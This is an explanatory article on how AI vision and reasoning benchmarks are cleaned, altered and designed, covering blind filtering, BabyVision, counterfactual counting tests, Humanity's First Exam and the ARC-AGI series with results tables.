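Asadi and colleagues propose a way to clean up existing tests, which they call B-Clean. It works as follows:

1. Each model in the comparison takes the whole test without images.
2. The tester removes every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. All the models then take the remaining questions with images.

They applied it to three tests, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

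| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before cleaning | 1,730 | 2,000 | 1,042 |
| Questions after cleaning | 428 | 514 | 240 |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Each test lost about three-quarters of its questions. Random guessing would have removed most of them, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of the questions can be answered without their picture. A question with four options survives three random guessers with probability (3/4)³, or 42%, so guessing alone would remove 58% of MMMU-Pro. With ten guessers it would remove 94%, so adding models shrinks the test regardless of the quality of the questions.

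Luck does not explain all of the three models' correct answers on MMMU-Pro without the image. If their successes had been independent, only about 15% of the questions would have survived the filter, but 25% did. The models tended to succeed on the same questions, as expected if some questions are easier than others to answer from the text. A tester could separate these questions from the lucky guesses by asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and removing only those that a model consistently gets right.

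All three models did about as well as random guessing on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, which is strange because they had scored 62% to 69% on the test its questions came from. GPT-5.1, which had the images, answered 37 of the 240 questions correctly (15.4%), while guessing among five options would give about 48. A score that low would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and the two Gemini models scored slightly above 20%, so these results are only weak evidence that the models do worse than guessing.

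The most likely reason is that the filter favours questions on which a model's expectations mislead it. In a set of leg-counting questions where most of the dogs have four legs and a few have five, every model would answer "four" without the picture. The filter would then remove all the questions about four-legged dogs and keep all those about five-legged ones. A MicroVQA question is also very likely to survive if its wording points to a wrong option or its official answer is wrong. A model can therefore use the images well on most of the original questions and still do badly on those that remain.

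The filter also removes much of the evidence that a model uses images. On the full MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly without images and about 641 with them, a gain of about 185. Only 37 of its correct answers with images were on questions that the filter kept. The remaining gain of about 148 came from questions the filter removed because some model, perhaps a different one, had answered them correctly without the image.

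Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that took no part in the cleaning. Such a model would have an advantage, because nobody has removed the questions it can answer without the image. They also point out that the ranking of the models that did take part changed on two of the three tests. The changes were small. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428, and on MedXpertQA-MM the same two models swapped places with a gap of about ten questions out of 514.

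### What a blind score says about the model

A high blind score is much stronger evidence against the test than against the model. On photographs of ordinary dogs, a model that counts the legs and one that always answers "four" both score 100%. Without the photographs, the first model guesses the usual number, so both score 100% again. The blind test shows that these photographs can't measure counting, but not which model counts.

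Asadi and colleagues sometimes describe accuracy without images as the "non-visual component" of a model's performance. This assumes that a model that could have answered from the text did so, but elsewhere they say plainly that they do not claim models never use images.

The gain from adding images is more informative about the model. GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with images than without, so it answered at least 28% of the questions correctly only when it had the images. It may have used the images on more questions than that, because they may also have turned some right answers wrong, and because it may have used them on questions it could have answered anyway. The researchers recommend that developers publish this difference next to the overall score, which would take little effort and give readers a good deal of information.

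They also suggest comparing the range of answers a model gives to one type of question with and without images. If the two ranges are alike, they argue, the model isn't basing its answers on the images. This test can fail in a case that matters in medicine. If 30% of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, a perfect model would answer "pneumonia" 30% of the time, but so would a model that had learned the hospital's rate and assigned the diagnosis at random. Only comparing the answers for each patient would tell the two models apart.

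### Puzzles that words do not help with

Instead of removing bad questions, researchers can write ones where knowledge helps little. Chen and colleagues did this in BabyVision, released in January 2026. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then chose 22 kinds of puzzle. The solver might have to follow a tangled line to its end, find the one shape that differs from the rest, work out how a folded sheet will look when opened, or continue a pattern.

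They started from about 100 example pictures and searched the web for similar ones, which gave them around 4,000. They discarded pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a step-by-step solution for each suitable picture, and two experts had to independently confirm that the answer was clear and came mainly from the picture. That left 388 questions, averaging 26 words each.

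Only 135 of the puzzles are multiple choice. If each of those had four options and the rest were impossible to guess, random answers would score about 9%. The true figure may be slightly higher because a few of the other puzzles have small numbers as answers. A model that can't see the picture has little information to answer from, so a score well above that is hard to explain unless the model used the picture or had already trained on the puzzles.

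Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, not far above guessing. The results varied a great deal between puzzles:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe crossing lines | 100% | 83% | 56% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| Solve a maze | 95% | 30% | 15% |
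| Count stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 21% | 16% |
| Find two identical shapes | 80% | 15% | 9% |
| Connect items along tangled lines | 90% | 13% | 32% |

The same models do well on tests of university-level knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 92.8% on MMMU. *Mirage* helps explain the difference, since a model can use knowledge from text to raise its score on MMMU but not on BabyVision.

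The team also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. This comparison is the weakest part of the study. Each of the 20 questions is worth five percentage points, so the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the six-year-olds is about four questions. All the children also came from one school and had a single 45-minute lesson to finish. The gap between models and adults is much more reliable because it is based on all 388 questions.

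### Why the models failed

Chen and colleagues argue that models fail because they turn the picture into something like a description and reason about that, which doesn't capture the exact curve of an outline or which line is which where two cross. In one of their examples, the solver has to trace lines from three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described a route for each line in detail, but switched lines at the crossings and mixed up two of the bins.

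The example is consistent with their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a model can also write a detailed route through a picture that does not exist. An image encoder that blurs fine lines would cause the same mistake before any language was involved.

Letting models draw the solution instead of putting it into words does not seem to fix the problem. The team adapted 280 of the puzzles so that an image generator could mark the solution on the picture, by tracing a path or circling a difference. Nano Banana Pro, the best of the three generators they tested, solved 18.3%. None of the three solved any of the mazes or connected any pair of items along tangled lines. Chen and colleagues warn that these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the questions and the grading differ. Nano Banana had also failed on the irregular mazes that Wiedemer and colleagues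 drew.

### A rapid rise

Scores on BabyVision rose very quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 19.2% in January, and Qwen3.8-Max, which the company released seven months later, scored 82.0%. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) translates the release notes, which include results for other companies' models. Each model was tested twice, once unaided and once with a code interpreter, which lets it write and run programs.

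| Model | Unaided | With a code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 91.3% |

With code, the best models come close to the adults' 94.1%. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or find a way through a maze. Claude Fable 5 more than doubled its score this way, so it must have understood most of the puzzles and known how to solve them. Without code, it lacked an accurate enough view of the picture. The answers still depend on the image, because a program has nothing to measure without one. But these scores measure the model and its tools together, so the middle column is a better guide to how well the model itself sees.

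Unaided scores have risen too, and model size doesn't fully explain the increase. Qwen reports results for two models with 27 billion parameters each: the older Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% unaided, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7%. The newer model is still an image encoder attached to a language model. Chen and colleagues had suggested that progress might need new designs or new training methods, and better training seems to have been enough. This also makes it less likely that the failures in January came from an unavoidable loss of information in turning pictures into language.

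The newer models may have become better at interpreting images in general, or they may have been trained on similar puzzles, in which case the skill is real but not emergent. Developers can write programs that generate as many mazes and folded sheets as they want, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training examples by the same method as the test. Contamination is also possible, because the questions and answers have been public since January and the pictures came from the web.

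Scores on other tests give mixed evidence. Between the two 27-billion-parameter models, the share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 34% on BabyVision, but only from 15.9% to 14.1% on RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes. If the newer model simply saw better, it should have improved more on RealWorldQA, unless most of the remaining mistakes have some other cause, such as unclear questions. However, Qwen3.8-Max scored much higher than Qwen3.7-Plus on two other tests of perception, rising from 42.8% to 60.8% on VisFactor and from 51.1% to 63.5% on PerceptionBench. Practice on BabyVision's puzzles alone probably wouldn't produce those gains, though practice on a wide range of puzzles might.

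Whatever its source, the rise shows that by August 2026 the best models could get precise information out of a picture when the text gave them little help, so it is no longer true that they only appear to see. But they may still not use the picture when the text offers an easier answer. Qwen3.7-Plus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on BabyVision, by 64.7% to 55.9%, but scored 36.6% to Gemini's 74.1% on VLMsAreBiased, the test by Vo and colleagues that includes the animals with an extra leg.

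## Tests with altered, reworded and repeated questions

A blind test shows whether a question needs its picture, but not whether a model uses the picture when it has one. To test that, researchers can change the picture, as with the five-legged dog, and see whether the answer changes too. They can also change details that should make no difference, such as the wording of the question or the names in a word problem. A model with a general ability should do as well as before. Researchers can also repeat the same question to see whether the model answers correctly every time.

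Sorting the answers to counterfactual images into correct, usual and other gives more information than accuracy alone. Suppose two models each score 50% when counting the legs in images of five-legged dogs. One answers "four" for nearly all the other images, so it probably relies on its prior. The other model's wrong answers are spread over three, six and seven, which suggests that it is counting inaccurately.

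### Familiar things with a part added or removed

In 2025, Vo and colleagues tested five models from the first half of that year: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They added legs to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars on flags, took pieces off chessboards and added rows to Sudoku grids. All five models had first named and counted the same things in ordinary pictures without a mistake. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers were ones that fit the unaltered pictures. They did worst on animals, scoring 2.5% for five-legged mammals and 1% for three-legged birds. They also struggled with yes/no questions, such as whether a five-legged dog was an animal with four legs.

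The test also included optical illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two circles of the same size look different in size because of the circles around them. Half the pictures were originals, and the researchers altered the other half so that the textbook answer was wrong. The models scored about 50%. A model that always gives the textbook answer would score exactly 50%, because it would be right on every original and wrong on every altered version, but a model that guesses would also score about 50%. Only the pattern of answers distinguishes the two, and Vo and colleagues found that the models strongly favoured the textbook answers.

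Alzahrani and colleagues built CounterCount to study counting alone, with more subjects and tighter controls. Each of its 554 pairs contains an ordinary picture and a version with a different number of ears, wheels or other parts. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, all released in 2026. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) went beyond counting with a test called PriVE-Bench. Its pictures include objects with missing parts, altered fashion logos, everyday things in the wrong colour, and brain scans in which the tumour comes from a different type of scan.

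| Test | Models | Ordinary images: correct | Altered images: correct | Altered: usual answer | Altered: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five, 2025 | 100% | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16, 2025–26 | 92% | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5, August 2025 | 78% | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 71% | 47% | 51% | 2% |

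The rows are not directly comparable, because the tests use different pictures and questions. In every test, though, accuracy fell sharply on altered pictures, and most wrong answers were ones that fit the ordinary picture. A model's score on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its score on altered ones. In CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures.

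The main prompts in PriVE-Bench were deliberately misleading. They reminded the model of what is usually true before asking about the picture, to test whether it would still answer from what was visible. GPT-5's fall from 78.3% to 46.7% therefore shows how it behaves when the text suggests the wrong answer, and it might do better with a neutral question. The scoring may also overstate how often models rely on the prior. On a yes/no question, every wrong answer matches the prior, so a model that guessed at random would score about 50% correct and 50% prior-following. Sun and colleagues also asked multiple-choice and open-ended questions, where a model has more ways to be wrong.

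CounterCount avoids this problem because its questions have four options. A model that picked its wrong answers at random would choose the usual number in a third of its mistakes, but the models chose it in 77% of theirs. When they had to write the number themselves, about three-quarters of their mistakes were still the usual number.

Newer models differ in how much they show this weakness. On the test by Vo and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, both from 2026, did much better than the 2025 average of 17%, but their scores were far apart. In most of the model families in CounterCount, larger versions did better on altered pictures. With reasoning switched off, however, none of the 16 models came close to its own score on ordinary pictures.

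### Miscounting or not counting

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would spread the wrong answers over many numbers. But a slightly wrong count can also give the usual number, so their results on missing parts are better evidence that poor counting isn't the problem.

The models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the researchers removed a part, and 22% to 36% of the time when they added parts. A tendency to overlook legs would not explain answering "four" for a three-legged dog, because the model would have to count a leg that is not there. Prior knowledge of the usual number explains the answer in both cases. A model may also assume that the missing leg is hidden behind another one. That would be reasonable for a real dog photographed from the side, but it is still a guess based on how many legs dogs usually have.

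Poor counting accounts for some of the errors. On altered pictures, the models were right 69% of the time when there were two of the part being counted, and 20% when there were seven or more. Accuracy did not fall as the number rose on ordinary pictures, where a model can recall that a spider has eight legs as easily as that a bird has two.

The kind of object mattered even more. Models got 82% of the altered houses right but only 20% of the altered insects and other bugs, for which they gave the usual number 73% of the time. Models presumably have a weaker prior to overcome with houses, because the number of windows varies while the number of legs on an insect is fixed and well known.

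Models seem to give the usual answer when they recognise the subject. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, such as the shoe around an Adidas logo, accuracy rose by 21 points. When they wrote the subject's name on the picture, accuracy fell by two to six points. The effect of blurring is small, but blurring cannot hide the subject completely, because two sharp wings in a blurred picture still show that it is a bird.

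Such errors can come from patterns within a picture as well as from general knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots in each cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. For that cell, the models often gave the number that fitted the pattern. They could not have learned that number from the web because the grids were new, so they must have inferred it from the neighbouring cells.

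### Does it help to point out the evidence?

Telling models to look closely may make them less likely to fall back on the usual answer, but the gain was small in one test. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were altered and asked them to count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%.

Sun and colleagues gave the models a crop of the altered part, or a panel that enlarged it, together with the same question. This helped the two commercial models they tested: crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and enlarged panels raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. For the six open models, which date from 2025, the more helpful of the two changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. Neither helped with counting on average, and enlarged panels lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, possibly because a close-up of one leg does not help a model keep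 track of all five.

The three-way split also shows that a crop made InternVL3.5-38B less likely to give the usual answer without helping it find the right one. The model gave the usual answer 2.8 points less often, but its accuracy fell by 5.7 points and its share of unclear or unrelated answers rose by 8.5.

These results probably overstate how much such tools would help in practice, because the researchers already knew which part of the picture to enlarge. A model working alone would have to detect something odd before it could zoom in on the right part.

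Seven of the eight models did better when shown the ordinary and altered pictures side by side, GPT-5 by 7.8 points and Gemma-3-27B by 11.4. Comparing two pictures is an easier task, though, since any difference between them shows which part matters. In Vo and colleagues' test, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models used more reasoning tokens, then fell. The fall does not prove that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because models tend to reason for longer about questions they find harder.

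### Solved examples can overcome a prior

In October 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues reported in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* that another remedy, putting solved examples in the prompt, worked much better. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, for instance, they showed the model other animals, some with the usual number of legs and some with an unusual number, each with the correct answer. A few examples should not help much if a model cannot count legs at all. But if it can count and normally recalls the usual number instead, they may be enough to make it count.

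The tests covered five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a road sign, and judging which way an object faces or where it is relative to another. With 16 examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the models had only learned from the examples how to format their answers, their scores should have risen on both kinds of picture.

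Four other model families of about 30 billion parameters also improved. The scores below combine ordinary and altered pictures.

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B (2025) | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| InternVL3.5 38B (2025) | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (2025) | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (2026) | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-4 31B (2026) | 75.2% | 86.6% |

Wang and colleagues describe the model as dividing its probability among several strategies, and the examples as shifting probability towards the strategy of looking. A simplified version with two strategies explains a puzzling detail in their results. Suppose the model looks carefully on a share *w* of the questions, and looking gives the right answer with probability *c*. On the rest it gives the usual answer, which is always right for ordinary pictures and always wrong for altered ones. Then

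accuracy on altered pictures = wc

accuracy on ordinary pictures = wc + (1 − w)

If examples raise *w* by *d*, accuracy rises by *cd* on altered pictures and falls by (1 − *c*)*d* on ordinary ones. A model that looks more often therefore gets fewer ordinary pictures right, unless it is always correct when it looks.

That happened with counting. The 32-billion model gained 32.6 points on altered pictures and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, while the 235-billion model gained 29.4 and lost 6.3. In both cases the formulas give a *c* of about 82%. Evidently the models could count the legs fairly well but not perfectly, and recalling the usual number had masked their errors on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues explain the loss in much the same way.

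The examples might instead have taught the models that odd animals are common in this test, and led them to avoid the usual answer whatever the picture showed. In that case, they would have lost at least as much on ordinary pictures as they gained on altered ones, but their losses were less than a quarter of their gains.

Examples helped smaller models less. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters improved by 11% or less on altered counting pictures, and the 8-billion model got worse at judging which way altered objects faced. Shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference to the small models, so they were hardly using the examples' content. Examples seem to help only when a model already has the ability and is large enough to work out what to do from them.

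A test without examples can therefore underestimate what a model can do, though people rarely attach 16 solved examples to a question.

### Are the altered pictures fair?

An edited picture can be ambiguous. For example, an image generator may add a leg that looks like a shadow or a tail, which makes "four" a reasonable answer. All four teams discarded unclear pictures by hand. Wang and colleagues used the strictest check. Two people labelled each picture without knowing what the editor had intended, and the researchers kept it only if both gave the intended answer. They also generated the ordinary pictures with the same software, so the models could not do worse on the altered pictures merely because those looked artificial. Sun and colleagues mixed web photographs with generated pictures and acknowledge that traces of editing may have influenced some answers.

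Altered pictures may also be harder in themselves. In CounterCount, the two pictures in a pair differ only in the part that the question is about, and people found both easy, with 98.9% correct on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on altered ones. The models' average accuracy was 42.1 points lower on the altered pictures, and they gave the usual answer on 39.1% of them. If nearly all of those answers came from recall, extra difficulty would explain only about three points of the drop. However, some of them must have been miscounts that matched the usual number, so difficulty probably explains more than that.

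Wang and colleagues tested the basic skill separately, using abstract drawings with no usual answer, and the models did well on these without examples. Editing a picture does not always make it harder, as the clean models in Park and colleagues' test for planted leaks showed.

People also make prior-following errors, such as reading past a repeated word in a sentence or missing a sixth finger in a photograph. The human score of 97.5% in CounterCount partly hides such errors, because it records the majority answer of 25 people who each saw the picture for a few seconds. If each person were right only 70% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The score shows that the pictures are clear enough for people as a group, but a typical person may score lower. Each model answered only once, so a fairer comparison would use either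 the average score of individual people or each model's most common answer over 25 attempts.

People scored 97.5% without being told that some images were altered, and 97.8% when they were told. Models improved by more than four points with the same warning. Since people had almost no room to improve, this is weak evidence that they and the models approach the task differently.

### New numbers and unfamiliar positions

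Researchers have used the same method on text. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, built from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned the problems into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing the steps of the solution. A model that can solve the original should be able to solve the variants. The models of the time scored differently from one version to the next and generally did worse when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark to the problems lowered their scores much further.

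Changing the numbers in a problem can make it harder as well as less familiar, since 37 × 48 takes more work than 3 × 12. The irrelevant remarks avoid this because they leave the arithmetic unchanged. The models in that study are now at least two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

With their three sets of chess positions, which range from common openings to pieces placed at random, Pleiss and colleagues varied familiarity while the rules stayed the same. They gave each position to the model as text, asked for the best move, and measured

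loss = value of the position before the move − value after it

in hundredths of a pawn, as judged by the chess program Stockfish. They set negative losses to zero and capped the loss at 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. A loss below 10 is about as good as the program's own choice, and one well above 100 is a serious blunder.

The models were GPT-3.5 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025), Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). All played worse as the positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, they did no better on the unfamiliar positions than a program that picks legal moves at random. Newer GPT models played better than older ones, but the improvement shrank with each generation, most of all on unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 played better when it reasoned for longer, but each extra token of reasoning brought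 a smaller relative gain on unfamiliar positions.

The comparison with random play is weaker evidence of poor move choice than it seems, because the random player never makes an illegal move. Suppose a model's legal moves lose a respectable 100 on average, but one move in five is illegal and counts as a loss of 1,000. Its average loss is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 280. Illegal moves alone could therefore make a model do as badly as random play, even if its legal moves were sensible.

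Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. All the models made them far more often in unfamiliar positions, although a bishop moves the same way in every position. A model that had learned the rules in a general form should apply them equally well everywhere. However, when pieces stand at random, the kings are often exposed, and a player whose king is under attack must respond to the threat, so more of the moves that look possible are illegal. Researchers could separate this effect from unfamiliarity by comparing familiar and unfamiliar positions with the same number of legal moves and the same threats to the king.

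The study tested the commercial models from 2025 and 2026 mostly at their lowest reasoning settings, so its results reflect their quick answers more than their best performance. All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

### Asking again

A model can also get a question right once and wrong the next time, because models usually choose each token partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, measured how consistently 18 models answer simple questions. Its name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

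Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. Each family starts from a seed question about a single skill, such as counting objects or following a rule. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The other three questions change the wording, the objects or the layout but need the same steps, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Each model answered every question six times, with no web search or code. The researchers then calculated several measures:

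| Measure | What the model must do | Result if each attempt has an independent 97% chance |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Get one attempt right | 97% |
| pass@4 | Get at least one of four attempts right | Almost 100% |
| pass^4 | Get all four attempts at a question right | 89% |
| family pass^4 | Get all four attempts right on all four questions in the family | 61% |

The last two figures are 0.97⁴ and 0.97¹⁶. Veo 3's maze score is a pass@10, because the test allowed ten attempts. But a company that wants a model to process invoices unsupervised needs to know the model's pass^4, or a stricter measure.

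The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and solved every family at least once. They averaged 85.8% on the strict family measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on that measure, with 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

The drop from about 97% to 85.8% is much smaller than it would be if mistakes were random, which would put the figure near 61%. The leading models must have made most of their mistakes on a small number of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got every attempt right in about 70% of families, not 92.4%. Its actual result is equivalent to failing about ten of the 136 families. If all its mistakes fell in those ten, it got roughly 30% of its attempts there wrong. The best models' failures therefore look more like specific weaknesses that show up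 on some attempts and not others than like lapses that could happen on any simple question.

The scores don't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected for failure. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if failing it would seem absurd. A random sample of simple questions would produce higher scores.

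The selection was not very strict, though. Each question got 20 attempts, four from each of five models. If every attempt had a 3% chance of an unlucky mistake, 46% of questions would qualify by chance (1 − 0.97²⁰). Some seeds may therefore have no particular difficulty, which is one reason the variants and repeated attempts are needed.

Faisal reports that people averaged 90.8% on the seed questions. Four people tried each question, and the researchers kept only those that at least three got right. The best models did better than people on single attempts, although the models' figure also includes the variants. People have no score equivalent to the family measure, but they would probably also make at least one mistake in 16 attempts. The test is good evidence that models are less reliable than their single-attempt scores suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

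Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Perception's share is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture, and these would account for 58% of the mistakes even if they were no harder than the others. But the models also made at least twice as many mistakes per question when there was a picture.

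This fits with the results on altered animals, but the cause may be different. Many of the pictures, such as a row of coffee mugs where four have no steam, have no usual answer that a model could give by default. Longer reasoning also reduced mistakes much less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones, so the models probably misread the picture and could not correct the error afterwards.

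## Tasks too new to have been memorised

A model may have trained on the original version of an altered question. To avoid this, researchers can use a task written after the model's training, or a problem that nobody had solved by then. The model cannot have memorised the answer to either. It may still have trained on similar tasks, so the result is more informative when the task resembles the training data less closely.

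### From puzzles to games

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, such as filling in each closed shape, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to another grid. (Researchers have also asked models to state the rule, using ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles in the same format.)

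The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviews the earlier tests. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did badly until developers trained them to reason before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

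The foundation kept the test puzzles secret, but developers can still train for them by having a model write millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In ARC puzzles each colour has a number, and the model receives only the numbers. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the standard ARC colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material, but that material could have come from the public puzzles, which anyone can legitimately train on, so this doesn't show that the model recalled the solution.

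ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets a grid of 64×64 squares in 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and selecting a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

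The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the other 134. As a practical check, they looked for a single program that could solve two of the games. If that program was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

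Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 hidden ones to test commercial models and another 55 for a competition. It made the hidden games harder and gave them mostly different rules. It disregards scores on the public games because a program can get 100% on all of them by replaying moves recorded from people, and it has released a program that does this.

### Scoring by number of actions

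To set a human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten finished every level. People can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but a typical person might not finish all of them.

For each level that a model completes,

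level score = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline. The ratio h/a cannot count for more than 1.15. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

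These rules produce very low scores for partial success. If every game had five levels, a model that finished only the first level of each, using twice as many actions as a human, would score 1.7%. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. The models may have completed some levels, but they cannot have got far.

The baseline is the median among the people who completed the level. Because it excludes those who failed, it is more demanding than an average person's performance, and on a hard final level it may come from two good players. In other ways the scoring favours the model, which can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. People had about 20 minutes per game, and their bonus was for finishing, not for using few moves.

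### How earlier models failed

Two later models did no better than the first ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of their games, together with the reasoning the models wrote, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Most often, a model learned what an action did without working out what it was for. By its sixth move in the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had discovered how to turn the bucket and how to apply paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern.

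The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. This resembles saying that a five-legged dog has four legs, except that here the models relied on prior knowledge of game rules rather than of animals.

In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. A test with only that level would have recorded a success, but the same mistake led the model to fail the second, which required it to push shapes into matching places.

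ARC Prize used AI coding tools for the first pass of this analysis and had a person check the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the examples of its thinking come from separate runs in which it was asked to describe what it was doing. It may have played differently in those runs.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores of later models on all three tests:

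| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

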